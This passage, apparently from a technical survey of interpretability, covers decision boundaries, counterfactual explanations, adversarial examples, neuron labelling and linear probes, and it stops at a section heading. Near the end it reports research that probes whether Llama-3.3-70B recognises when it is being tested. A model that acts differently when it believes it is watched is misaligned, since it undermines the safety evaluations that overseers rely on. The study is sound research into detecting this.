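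Somepalli and colleagues plotted slices to find out whether training the same design twice gives the same boundary. They trained seven designs three times each from different random starting weights. On a slice through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, the convolutional networks all had similar regions. Two designs that process images as patches, a vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Fully connected networks had the most fragmented regions.

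To score the agreement between two networks, the researchers took 500 random triples of training images, classified 2,500 points on each slice with both networks, and calculated the share that received the same label. The table gives some of the scores for pairs of training runs of the same design. SGD is the standard training algorithm, and SAM modifies it to favour solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights.

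| Design | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| ViT | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

Different convolutional designs also agreed closely, while ViT, MLP-Mixer and the fully connected network differed from them and from each other. Training a network to imitate another network's outputs usually brought its boundaries closer to that network's than ordinary training did.

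Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and ViT make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries. Their accuracy figures don't support the claim about similar predictions. ResNet-18 is right on 95.3% of the test images and ViT on 75.5%, so the two must disagree on at least about a fifth of them. The ViT was small and trained only on CIFAR-10, and some of the difference in boundaries may come from its lower accuracy rather than its architecture.

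Width had a clearer effect. The widest convolutional network in the comparison was the most reproducible. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the width of ResNet-18 and gave 20% of the training images a wrong label. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak came at about a sixth of the standard width, near the point where the network is just wide enough to fit its training data. At that width, the slices broke up into many small regions, and the predictions of retrained copies matched much less often. Very narrow and very wide networks had fewer regions, and the predictions of their retrained copies matched well.

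Somepalli and colleagues attribute the better performance of wide networks to the disappearance of fragments that the network never needed in order to fit the data. Wide networks do not seem to improve by shrinking the patches of wrong answers around mislabelled images, because beyond the peak, the average distance from a mislabelled image to the edge of its region grew.

*Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the link between fragmentation and test error on another family of convolutional networks, with 10% of the labels randomized. Slices through the activations of hidden layers showed the same pattern, although deeper layers had fewer regions. Fragmentation was very low before training, then rose and fell with the validation error during training.

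They also tested whether slices can predict how well a network will generalize, using a public benchmark of trained image classifiers. Three measures were scored on the benchmark's test tasks: the number of regions (17.0), the share of the slice covered by classes that none of the three photographs belongs to (25.9), and a measure based on distance to the boundary (27.3). The size of the stray regions therefore seems to predict generalization better than their number.

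Later measurements away from these slices are consistent with what the slices show for convolutional networks. Paiton and colleagues found that the curvature of the boundary changed little from one random seed to another. Comparing labels is also a coarse test, because two networks can give a point the same label with very different confidence. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) instead compare the distributions of logit gaps from different runs in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*. This detects differences in confidence, but two runs could have the same distribution and still disagree about particular inputs.

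### Boundaries that a language model learns from its prompt

A language model can learn a classification task from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and the resulting decision boundary depends on both the model and the prompt. If each example is a pair of numbers, the boundary can be plotted in two dimensions without a slice or projection.

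In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models between 8 and 256 such pairs, labelled "Foo" or "Bar", then asked each model about every point on a 50 × 50 grid, one point per query. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, such as Llama-3-8B. Even when a straight line separated the two classes, every model produced scattered patches of the wrong colour. With more examples, accuracy on new points rose, for some models about as fast as for classical methods, but the patches remained.

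Shuffling the same 32 examples in the prompt moved Llama-3-8B's boundary, and renaming the labels also moved boundaries. Storing Llama-2-7B's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 flipped answers mainly where the model gave both classes a probability near 50%. The researchers had run all the open models at 8 bits to save memory, so reduced precision may have contributed to the patches in their other plots. Fine-tuning a model on many artificial classification tasks smoothed its boundary, but fine-tuning it on the examples in the prompt did not. Training only on tasks with straight boundaries also helped with curved boundaries and with three or four classes.

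These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. *Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) still reported a jagged boundary for a system based on the small model Phi-3, and compared its shape to the boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the closest examples.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on recent models. They gave 60 labelled points from each of 20 two-dimensional tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, asked it to label the points of a 20 × 20 grid in shuffled batches, and took a majority vote. On 91.6% of the grid, the answers matched those of a Gaussian process, a classical method that relies mainly on nearby examples. Most of the mismatches were near boundaries or in ambiguous areas. The methods that best matched Qwen3-235B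 were also based on distance.

This looks far more orderly than the plots from 2024, but the experiments differ. Garnelo and Czarnecki took a majority vote, which removes random flips, one possible cause of scattered patches, and their grid has less than a sixth as many points. They also didn't vary the order of the examples, the label names or the precision of the weights. It is still unknown whether a single run of a recent model gives a fragmented boundary, or one that shifts when these details change.

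Their other results show that the tidy boundary in two dimensions doesn't show how Claude treats a wider table. When they re-expressed two-dimensional tasks in up to 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two, Claude's accuracy dropped sharply, while the classical methods' accuracy held steady or improved. On real tables with more columns, the best of 252 classical models matched only 64.8% of Claude's answers.

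Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, mapped a boundary that depends on what the model learned in training. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a person earns over $50,000, for all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. Across 50 rewordings of the question, the answers changed only in a narrow band around the boundary. This boundary was more stable than those in the 2024 plots, which could be because the model is larger or because it was given no examples in the prompt.

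### Text has no points in between

Two photographs can be blended into an image halfway between them, but sentences can't be blended this way. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's boundary as the set of prompts whose two most likely answers are equally probable. Real prompts may never produce an exact tie, so in practice researchers look for nearby prompts that get different answers, and they have to decide what counts as "nearby".

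*Paraphrases* keep the meaning and change the wording, so a boundary among them shows where the model reacts to wording alone. *Edits* change one word at a time, as in text-based counterfactual explanations. Distance is the number of words changed, so adding "not" is a tiny step even though it reverses the meaning. Mayne and colleagues note that finding the closest prompt that gets a different answer is very hard in free text because the possibilities are unlimited, so they used a question with only 1,920 versions.

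*Embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, can vary continuously, so researchers can plot slices through them, as with images, though most points on a slice don't correspond to any text. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) started from the prompt "The capital of France is" and altered its embedding until Llama-3.1-8B's two top tokens almost tied. They plotted slices that extended only 0.00000001 in each direction, and each slice contained between 779 and 866 regions. They attribute this fragmentation to rounding errors, which grow as they pass through the layers. At this scale the picture shows the computer's arithmetic rather than anything the model learned, but the effects of larger changes to the input outweigh the rounding errors.

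The answers cause trouble as well. Qwen3-8B has about 152,000 possible tokens and can write more than 32,000 of them, so the number of possible answers has about 170,000 digits. Liang and colleagues sample K answers to each prompt and calculate

(log P(most likely answer) − log P(second most likely))²

which is zero at a tie. With 10,000 samples, they report an error below 64 for 90% of estimates. That is a loose guarantee, because a value of 64 means that one answer is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the other. An estimate with that error could mistake a tie for a strong preference. The pictures they publish use 2,500 samples or fewer.

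Those pictures show a smoother, flatter surface for models after safety training than before it, on a set of harmful requests. The heights at the prompts are estimates from the model, but the researchers positioned the prompts by dimensionality reduction and filled the gaps by interpolation, so the surface between prompts is partly a product of the plotting method. A low point is also ambiguous, because it may mark a prompt where the model might either refuse or comply, or one where it will certainly refuse but has two equally good ways to phrase the refusal.

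## Counterfactual explanations

Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant who earns £30,000. A counterfactual explanation is that the model would have approved the same application with an income of £45,000. The reason given for the decision is the difference between the original input and one just across the decision boundary. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) use this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

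The lender doesn't have to explain how the model works internally, and anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by running the changed input through it. Attribution scores are a poor substitute, because attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than guessing at whether a higher income would help.

### Trading distance against the outcome

Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

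λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output, d is a measure of distance, and λ sets how much reaching y′ matters compared with staying close to x. The method repeats the search with larger values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′, and it starts from several random points because a search can get stuck.

Suppose the small network's input is (1, 1), both coordinates are limited to the range 0 to 1, y′ is 0.5 and d is the sum of the absolute changes. With λ = 4, the best solution is to stay at (1, 1). With λ = 10, it is (0.55, 0), where f is 0.55 and the answer is still "yes". With λ = 100, it is (0.505, 0). As λ grows, the solutions approach the closest counterfactual, (0.5, 0), but do not reach it for any finite λ.

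Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, use a different first term, which falls to zero once the output is a set distance past the threshold. Pushing an applicant's predicted probability of approval all the way to 1 would require larger changes than the applicant needs to be approved.

### Few changes and plausible values

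People can follow an explanation more easily if it changes only one or two features. Wachter and colleagues encourage this through the distance measure:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Squared differences would lead the search to spread the change over all the features, because the first small step in any of them adds almost no penalty. With absolute differences, each further step in a feature adds the same penalty as the first, so the search concentrates on the features that move the output most relative to the penalty they add.

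The effect appears in a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. The table lists the changes that would have raised one student's predicted grade to the average.

| Distance measure | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's real data | 2.4 | 28.5 | black |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 4.8 | 29.4 | white |
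| Squared differences, scaled | 2.6 | 35.7 | white |
| Absolute differences, scaled | 2.4 | 35.8 | white |

The unscaled version gives a grade average above the maximum on the usual four-point scale. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the first searches returned values such as −0.4, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the closer result. Every version changes the student's race, which is evidence that the prediction depends on it. An explanation that left race unchanged would not prove that the prediction doesn't depend on race, since it describes only one way to cross the decision boundary.

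Keeping a counterfactual plausible can require changing more inputs. If the small network's inputs could take any value, minimizing absolute distance would give (1, −0.25), which changes only x₂ but requires a negative amount of smoke. Within the range 0 to 1, changing one input alone cannot turn "yes" into "no", because the other keeps the output at 1. The explanation therefore has to change both, which raises the total change from 1.25 to 1.5. Range limits still allow unlikely combinations of values, such as a huge loan with a tiny monthly repayment.

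### Changes a person can make

An applicant can't become younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search over actions a instead of over inputs:

minimize cost(a) so that f(x + a) = "approve" and a is in A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. It can exclude any change to age, and include gaining a doctorate but not losing one. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as the ability to change a decision through such actions. In their hypothetical example, a rejected applicant could get credit by reducing their number of credit cards from five to three, or their debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

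Their program finds the easiest action that would change the decision or proves that none exists, and in their experiments it took less than a tenth of a second. The proof matters because an ordinary search can miss an action that exists. In the small network, if the first detector's reading is stuck at 1, no change in the second detector's reading can change the "yes", so there is no recourse.

The method covers only linear classifiers and models that can be rewritten in that form. A lender with such a model could guarantee recourse to everyone by using only features people can change, provided the model doesn't give everyone the same answer. But fixed features can make predictions more accurate and harder to manipulate. The guarantee may also be of little use if the only available action is to raise an income from $50,000 to $1 million.

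### Several alternatives

The closest counterfactual may recommend the one change that a particular applicant can't make. Mothilal and colleagues therefore look for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together, and minimize

average miss + λ₁·(average distance from x) − λ₂·det(K)

The "miss" measures how far an alternative falls short of the desired output. K is a table of similarities with entries 1/(1 + distance between cᵢ and cⱼ), and its determinant measures variety. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. For (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.25) in the small network, D is 0.75 and the determinant is 0.67. Including the second alternative adds variety, but it requires a total change of 1.75 instead of 1.5.

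Mothilal and colleagues leave the number of changed features out of this formula because it is hard to optimize, and reduce it after generating the counterfactuals. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) combines diversity, distance, sparsity and plausibility in a single loss. In both methods, the weights depend on a judgement about which changes people find easy, which can't be learned from the data. Mothilal and colleagues count any change of category as a distance of 1, although they point out that getting a new degree is much harder than most other changes.

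### The same search finds adversarial examples

When the input is a photograph rather than a loan application, a search for the smallest change that alters the output will usually return an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the output of DeepFool, the boundary search, as "a counterfactual by a different name". Because counterfactuals are supposed to explain the model and adversarial examples to fool it, researchers have looked for a way to distinguish the two.

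Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by their aims. An attacker usually wants a change nobody will notice, often spread over thousands of pixels, while an explanation should make a few obvious changes. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard the two as formally equivalent and argue that the difference is whether the features mean something to people, as "income" does to an applicant but the brightness of one pixel doesn't.

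*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) proposes two differences between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. First, an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A digit classifier that is never wrong would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9. Second, a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different output, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. The paper argues that neither realism nor the area of application defines the difference, because attackers sometimes want realistic inputs too, and people have built attacks on lending models by changing features that experts consider irrelevant.

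The argument shows that the two ideas are distinct, but the test works only when the correct answer is known. People can tell whether a picture shows a 3, but nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant with £45,000 would have repaid the loan. This makes the test hard to apply where counterfactual explanations are most common.

In practice the methods overlap heavily. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) showed that when the model's score is linear near the input, the method of Wachter and colleagues takes practically the same step as DeepFool if it uses squared distance and a large enough λ. Pawelczyk and colleagues also trained neural networks on records of defendants and on income data, and compared the changes that different methods made to the same inputs. The table gives the average rank correlations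 between those changes.

| Counterfactual method, data | Carlini and Wagner's attack | DeepFool | Generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues, defendants | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Wachter and colleagues, incomes | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Generative, defendants | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Generative, incomes | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

A method's search procedure mattered more than whether it was designed to explain or to attack. However, the researchers let every feature change to make the comparison fair to the attacks. This choice removed one of the main restrictions that make a counterfactual useful to an applicant.

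The generative methods in the table are meant to keep results realistic. A generative model G turns a short code into an input that resembles the training data, and the search changes the code instead of the input:

minimize ‖δ‖ so that G(code + δ) gets a different label

With a generative method, every candidate counterfactual for a photograph is a picture the generator can produce. If the generator is good, a changed label should come with a visible change, such as an extra stroke on a digit, rather than faint noise. But realism doesn't separate explanations from adversarial attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that a generative counterfactual method and a generative attack have the same objective if they use the same generator and every feature may change.

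A realistic counterfactual depends on the generator as well as the classifier. If the classifier reacts to faint patterns that the generator never produces, the explanation will not show this. An engineer looking for faults may learn more from the adversarial example, which accurately shows how the model behaves, even though it is a poor explanation for anyone else. The other remedy is to change the model. Adversarial training can make the counterfactual changes more meaningful, but it often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat.

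### When the advice fails

A counterfactual describes one model at one moment, but people act on it later, when the model or their circumstances may have changed. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who is refused a loan and would have got it with €5,000 more in annual salary and one fewer outstanding loan. Five years later the applicant meets both conditions, but the lender refuses again because the applicant is older or a different algorithm now makes the decision. Ustun and colleagues define recourse for a fixed model, and Mothilal and colleagues also assume the model doesn't change.

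*Retraining and equally good models.* Networks that perform equally well on real data can lead to different advice as well as different feature rankings. The advice for the small network was (0.5, 0), but its equally good alternative, min(1, 2·x₁ + x₂), outputs 1 there, which is still a "yes". The alternative's own closest counterfactual is (0, 0.5), which fails on the small network. Each explanation is correct for its own network, but either may stop working after the next round of training.

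One remedy is to choose a counterfactual well past the boundary. Freiesleben cites evidence that adversarial examples further from the boundary transfer better between models, and the same should hold for counterfactuals. Moving the counterfactual from (0.5, 0) to (0.25, 0) makes both networks output "no", but increases its straight-line distance from (1, 1) from 1.12 to 1.25. Moving it only to (0.4, 0) would not have been enough.

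Another option is to train several models and find the closest point that all of them classify as an approval. For these two networks, that point is (1/6, 1/6), at a distance of 1.18. The applicant has to change less than with a blind margin, but the lender has to pay for the extra training, and the next model may differ from all the ones it tried. The lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then have to lend to some people whom its new model classifies as bad risks.

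Changing one feature in the world often changes others. Mothilal and colleagues warn that a counterfactual search that ignores this may produce advice to get a higher degree and become younger. They propose filtering out suggestions that break known causal rules. The filter is simple, but someone has to write the rules, and it may leave few suggestions or none.

Wachter and colleagues hold all features constant except the ones they change. A full causal model would also predict what else changes when a person acts, and in causal research a counterfactual includes all of these downstream effects. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, therefore avoid the word "counterfactual" for explanations of the usual kind, and they say that accurate recourse requires reliable causal modelling.

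Counterfactual explanations are designed to treat features as independent, because causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. This assumption works much better for correcting errors than for giving advice. For example, if a lender recorded an applicant's income wrongly, correcting the figure changes nothing else on the form.

A causal link between inputs can change the counterfactual, as the smoke detectors show. If both hang in the same room, their readings rise and fall together, so (0.5, 0) can't happen. Clearing the smoke moves both readings along the line from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the answer turns to "no" at (1/6, 1/6). This is the same point that worked for both networks, because they disagree only about readings that never occur. Realistic advice can therefore protect against arbitrary differences between equally good models, though not against a change in the lender's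 policy.

### Edited text

For a text classifier, a counterfactual is an edited version of the text that gets a different label. Algorithms usually find one by replacing keywords, such as "terrible" with "great" in a film review, and running the classifier after each replacement. A separate language model can also write the edited versions. More simply, a chatbot user can ask the model what would have changed its answer.

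A language model can be asked to explain its answer by editing the input so that its answer would change. The edit may not work, because the model writes it without running itself on the edited text. The explanation is valid only if the edit does change the model's answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models often failed this test, especially on mathematics. In one example, a model had to revise a word problem so that the answer became 25, but the correct answer to its revised problem was 22.

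The test result also depended heavily on whether the original answer and the request for an edit were still in the conversation. The test therefore needs a new conversation. Otherwise the model may give the expected answer because it can see which answer the edit was supposed to produce.

### Asking for the smallest edit

A large edit can change an answer without revealing much about the boundary. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured both whether an edit changed the answer (its validity) and how large it was. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on their income question and two similar ones about house prices and heart disease. Each question had few enough versions for the researchers to find the smallest edit that changed the answer.

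When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models gave edits on the income question that were valid 97% of the time on average. But across all three questions, only 2.9% of edits matched the smallest possible edit. Edits by OpenAI's o3 always changed its answer, but on house prices they overshot the boundary by an average of 42% of the full range of the data. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, so the user learns only that a very large house would cost more.

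Asking for the smallest edit lowered the share of valid edits on the income question to 36% and raised exact matches across the three questions to 14.9%. Most edits now stopped short of the decision boundary, which is arguably worse, since a user who trusted one would expect a different answer and not get it.

Mayne and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- *An unstable boundary.* Of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid edits on the income question, 91.4% stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings.
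- *Poor arithmetic.* Some models did struggle to compare distances, but o3 picked the closest of four options every time in 1,000 trials and still failed the main task.
- *No attempt at self-prediction.* In 30 written reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the edited question, and it often referred to the classifier as if it were some other system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

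The third cause fits the evidence best, although a reasoning trace may leave out part of what determines a model's output.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report much higher success with ordinary text. They asked ten open models to make minimal edits to film reviews and to texts paired with a statement that might or might not follow from them. The table shows the share of edits that changed the model's own answer under the simplest prompt.

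| Model | Film reviews | Does the statement follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 22% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80% | 65% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size came with an average gain of about 12 percentage points, though the Llama results for film reviews barely improved between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link with general ability, but nearly all the improvement here occurs among models smaller than any whose size they report.

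The two studies' tasks also differed in difficulty. A model can reverse a review by replacing negative words with their opposites, but this moves the review far past the decision boundary, and nobody can calculate the smallest edit that would have worked. In one example from Kalyvas and colleagues, the "minimal" edit to a one-sentence review replaced nearly every word after "The movie was". Mayne and colleagues' models had to find the exact age or floor area at which the answer changes. High success on reviews therefore shows that large models can identify which words push their answer one way or the other, but not that they can locate the point at which it changes.

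Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model to list the decisive words and then edit only those. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as relevant. The researchers conclude that this made the explanations less faithful, but their figures are mixed. Averaged over all models and both tasks, 63% of these edits changed the answer, compared with 62% under the simplest prompt and 65% when the model kept the earlier conversation. For the three largest Qwen models, however, that share fell on both tasks.

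Both studies used models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current models may do better. Running the edited text in a new conversation takes one extra query and shows whether the edit works.

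## Testing whether activations encode a concept

Counterfactual explanations describe changes to features that the input already contains, such as an applicant's income or the words of a review. Stripes and the past tense are not features of this kind, so to find out whether a network registers them, researchers examine its activations. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept c as a function that gives every input a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). To detect the concept, a researcher looks for a function e that recovers this value from the activation h(x) alone:

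e(h(x)) ≈ c(x)

A unit's output can partly predict a concept that the unit doesn't encode. The small network's ReLU unit outputs 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at the other three on/off inputs. The rule "x₁ is on if the unit outputs 0, and off otherwise" is right for three of the four inputs, or 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same rule is also right 75% of the time for x₂, and always right for "at least one detector is on". The unit encodes this last concept, and its output partly predicts x₁ only because x₁ is related to that concept.

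### Matching units to labelled regions

The simplest test looks at a single unit. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied it to convolutional image networks, where each unit is a filter that produces an activation map for every image.

1. Collect images whose regions carry concept labels. Their dataset covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.
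2. Run all the images through the network and find the unit's cutoff, the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above the cutoff as active.
4. For each concept, compare the active pixels with the labelled ones across the whole dataset, using a score called intersection over union (IoU).
5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

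IoU = (pixels both active and labelled) / (pixels active, labelled or both)

If 40 pixels are active, 60 are labelled and 25 are both, the union contains 40 + 60 − 25 = 75 pixels and the IoU is 25/75, or 0.33.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient because an active region and a labelled region of equal size can reach it by sharing less than 8% of their area. But the cutoff in step 2 keeps scores low. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the unit is active on 0.5%, the unit scores only 0.1 even when all its active pixels fall within the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of matches but not how networks rank.

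To check the labels, they asked people to judge the units of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes. The table uses the fuller figures from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). For the units people could interpret, the last two columns give the share of descriptions that raters accepted.

| Convolutional layer | Units people could interpret | Colour units | Object units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
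|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 36 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 44 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 12 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Colours dominate the first layer, and objects dominate the last. The automatic labels are also much better in the last layer, though raters still rejected more than a quarter of those.

A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, using 1,825 concepts and a cutoff of 1% instead of 0.5%. The units matched 51 types of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched aeroplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, but a threshold on its peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over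 the two groups. The network had been trained only on scene labels, such as "airfield" and "hangar".

The concepts that a network's units detect depend on the task it was trained for. A network that learned to add colour to grey photographs developed almost no units that detect colour. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an object classifier to recognise scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs began to detect waterfalls.

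The method can find only concepts in its labelled dataset, so a unit that responds consistently to something else will score badly. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina et al., 2025) describes an extension called CLIP-Dissect, which replaces the labelled regions with a model that relates images to text. Researchers can then test any list of words, but the result also depends on how well the second model relates the images to those words.

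### Neurons with several meanings

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 activations of AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaces each one with a random mixture of them all. The rotation loses no information, because the network computes the same outputs if the next layer reverses it. But the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%, so individual units in this network matched concepts better than random mixtures did. The experiment also shows that a layer can contain a concept even when no single unit matches it.

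Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. This has several possible causes.

*Concepts at an angle to the neurons.* Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "cat" by the activation (1, 1) and "car" by (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, but the two directions are perpendicular, so half the sum of the neurons' activations recovers "cat" exactly and half their difference recovers "car". The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways neurons can have several meanings even when a layer has enough dimensions to represent every concept separately.

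A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons through superposition. Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation then depends on all three concepts. The activation along one concept's direction is 1 when only that concept is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. When two concepts are both present, the activation along each one's direction is only 0.5, so superposition works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

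A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may just be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that most neurons shared between two senses of a word encode the word form, and that only a small remainder reflects superposition. Standard measures count all of this overlap as superposition.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Neurons can still be useful units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's fully connected layers are as sparse a basis as the directions that sparse autoencoders learn.

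### When top examples mislead

A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT's final layer with four collections of text. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one collection would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron encodes.

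The researchers then annotated sets of ten top sentences, mixed with random sets, without knowing which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Since patterns were about as common for random directions as for neurons, a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is hardly evidence that the neuron has a special meaning.

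Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the layout of BERT's activations. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be similar, whatever the direction represents. Some concepts did extend beyond these local groups. The word "quick" became steadily rarer among the Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Of the neuron–word pairs tested, 27% showed a steady trend in novels, but only 7% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

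The same thing can happen with images. In the rotated version of AlexNet, Zhou, Bau and colleagues found mixtures of units whose top images looked like a very consistent set of heads, but whose IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. A score computed over all the data is less likely to mislead than a page of the best examples, though it can also change with the dataset.

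### Linear probes

If a concept is spread over many neurons, a weighted sum may recover it when no single neuron does. A linear probe learns the weights from examples:

1. Collect inputs with and without the concept, and set some aside for testing.
2. Run them through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activation h at one layer. For text, this can be the activation at the last token or an average over all tokens.
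3. Train a classifier on these activations. Logistic regression, a common choice, estimates the probability of the concept as 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), where w and b are the learned weights and constant.
4. Measure accuracy on the test inputs, and repeat for the other layers.

A version that needs less compute skips the training in step 3. It subtracts the average activation for inputs without the concept from the average for inputs with it, then scores new inputs by how far their activations lie along the resulting direction.

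*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) used this version to test whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct distinguishes tests from real use. If it does, its behaviour in safety tests may not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere. Asking the model directly would itself suggest a test, so the researchers instead built six sets of contrasting prompts, such as identical questions about being evaluated that end in "yes" or "no". They computed a direction for each set at each of the model's 80 layers, which produced 480 probes.

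Nguyen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On a public dataset about situational awareness, the probe from the best layer for each of the six sets scored between 0.642 and 0.829, and the best probes came from layers 23 and 24. These figures are somewhat inflated because they used the same dataset to choose the layers and to report the scores. The top probe was also trained on that dataset. The runner-up, which scored 0.816, was trained on other prompts and generalized best to further datasets, so they used it for the rest of their work.

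Simpler alternatives to the probe scored lower: random directions with matching statistics scored 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. The probe therefore detects more than length or punctuation, but these comparisons don't establish that it detects testing.

### Does the probe read the concept or learn it?

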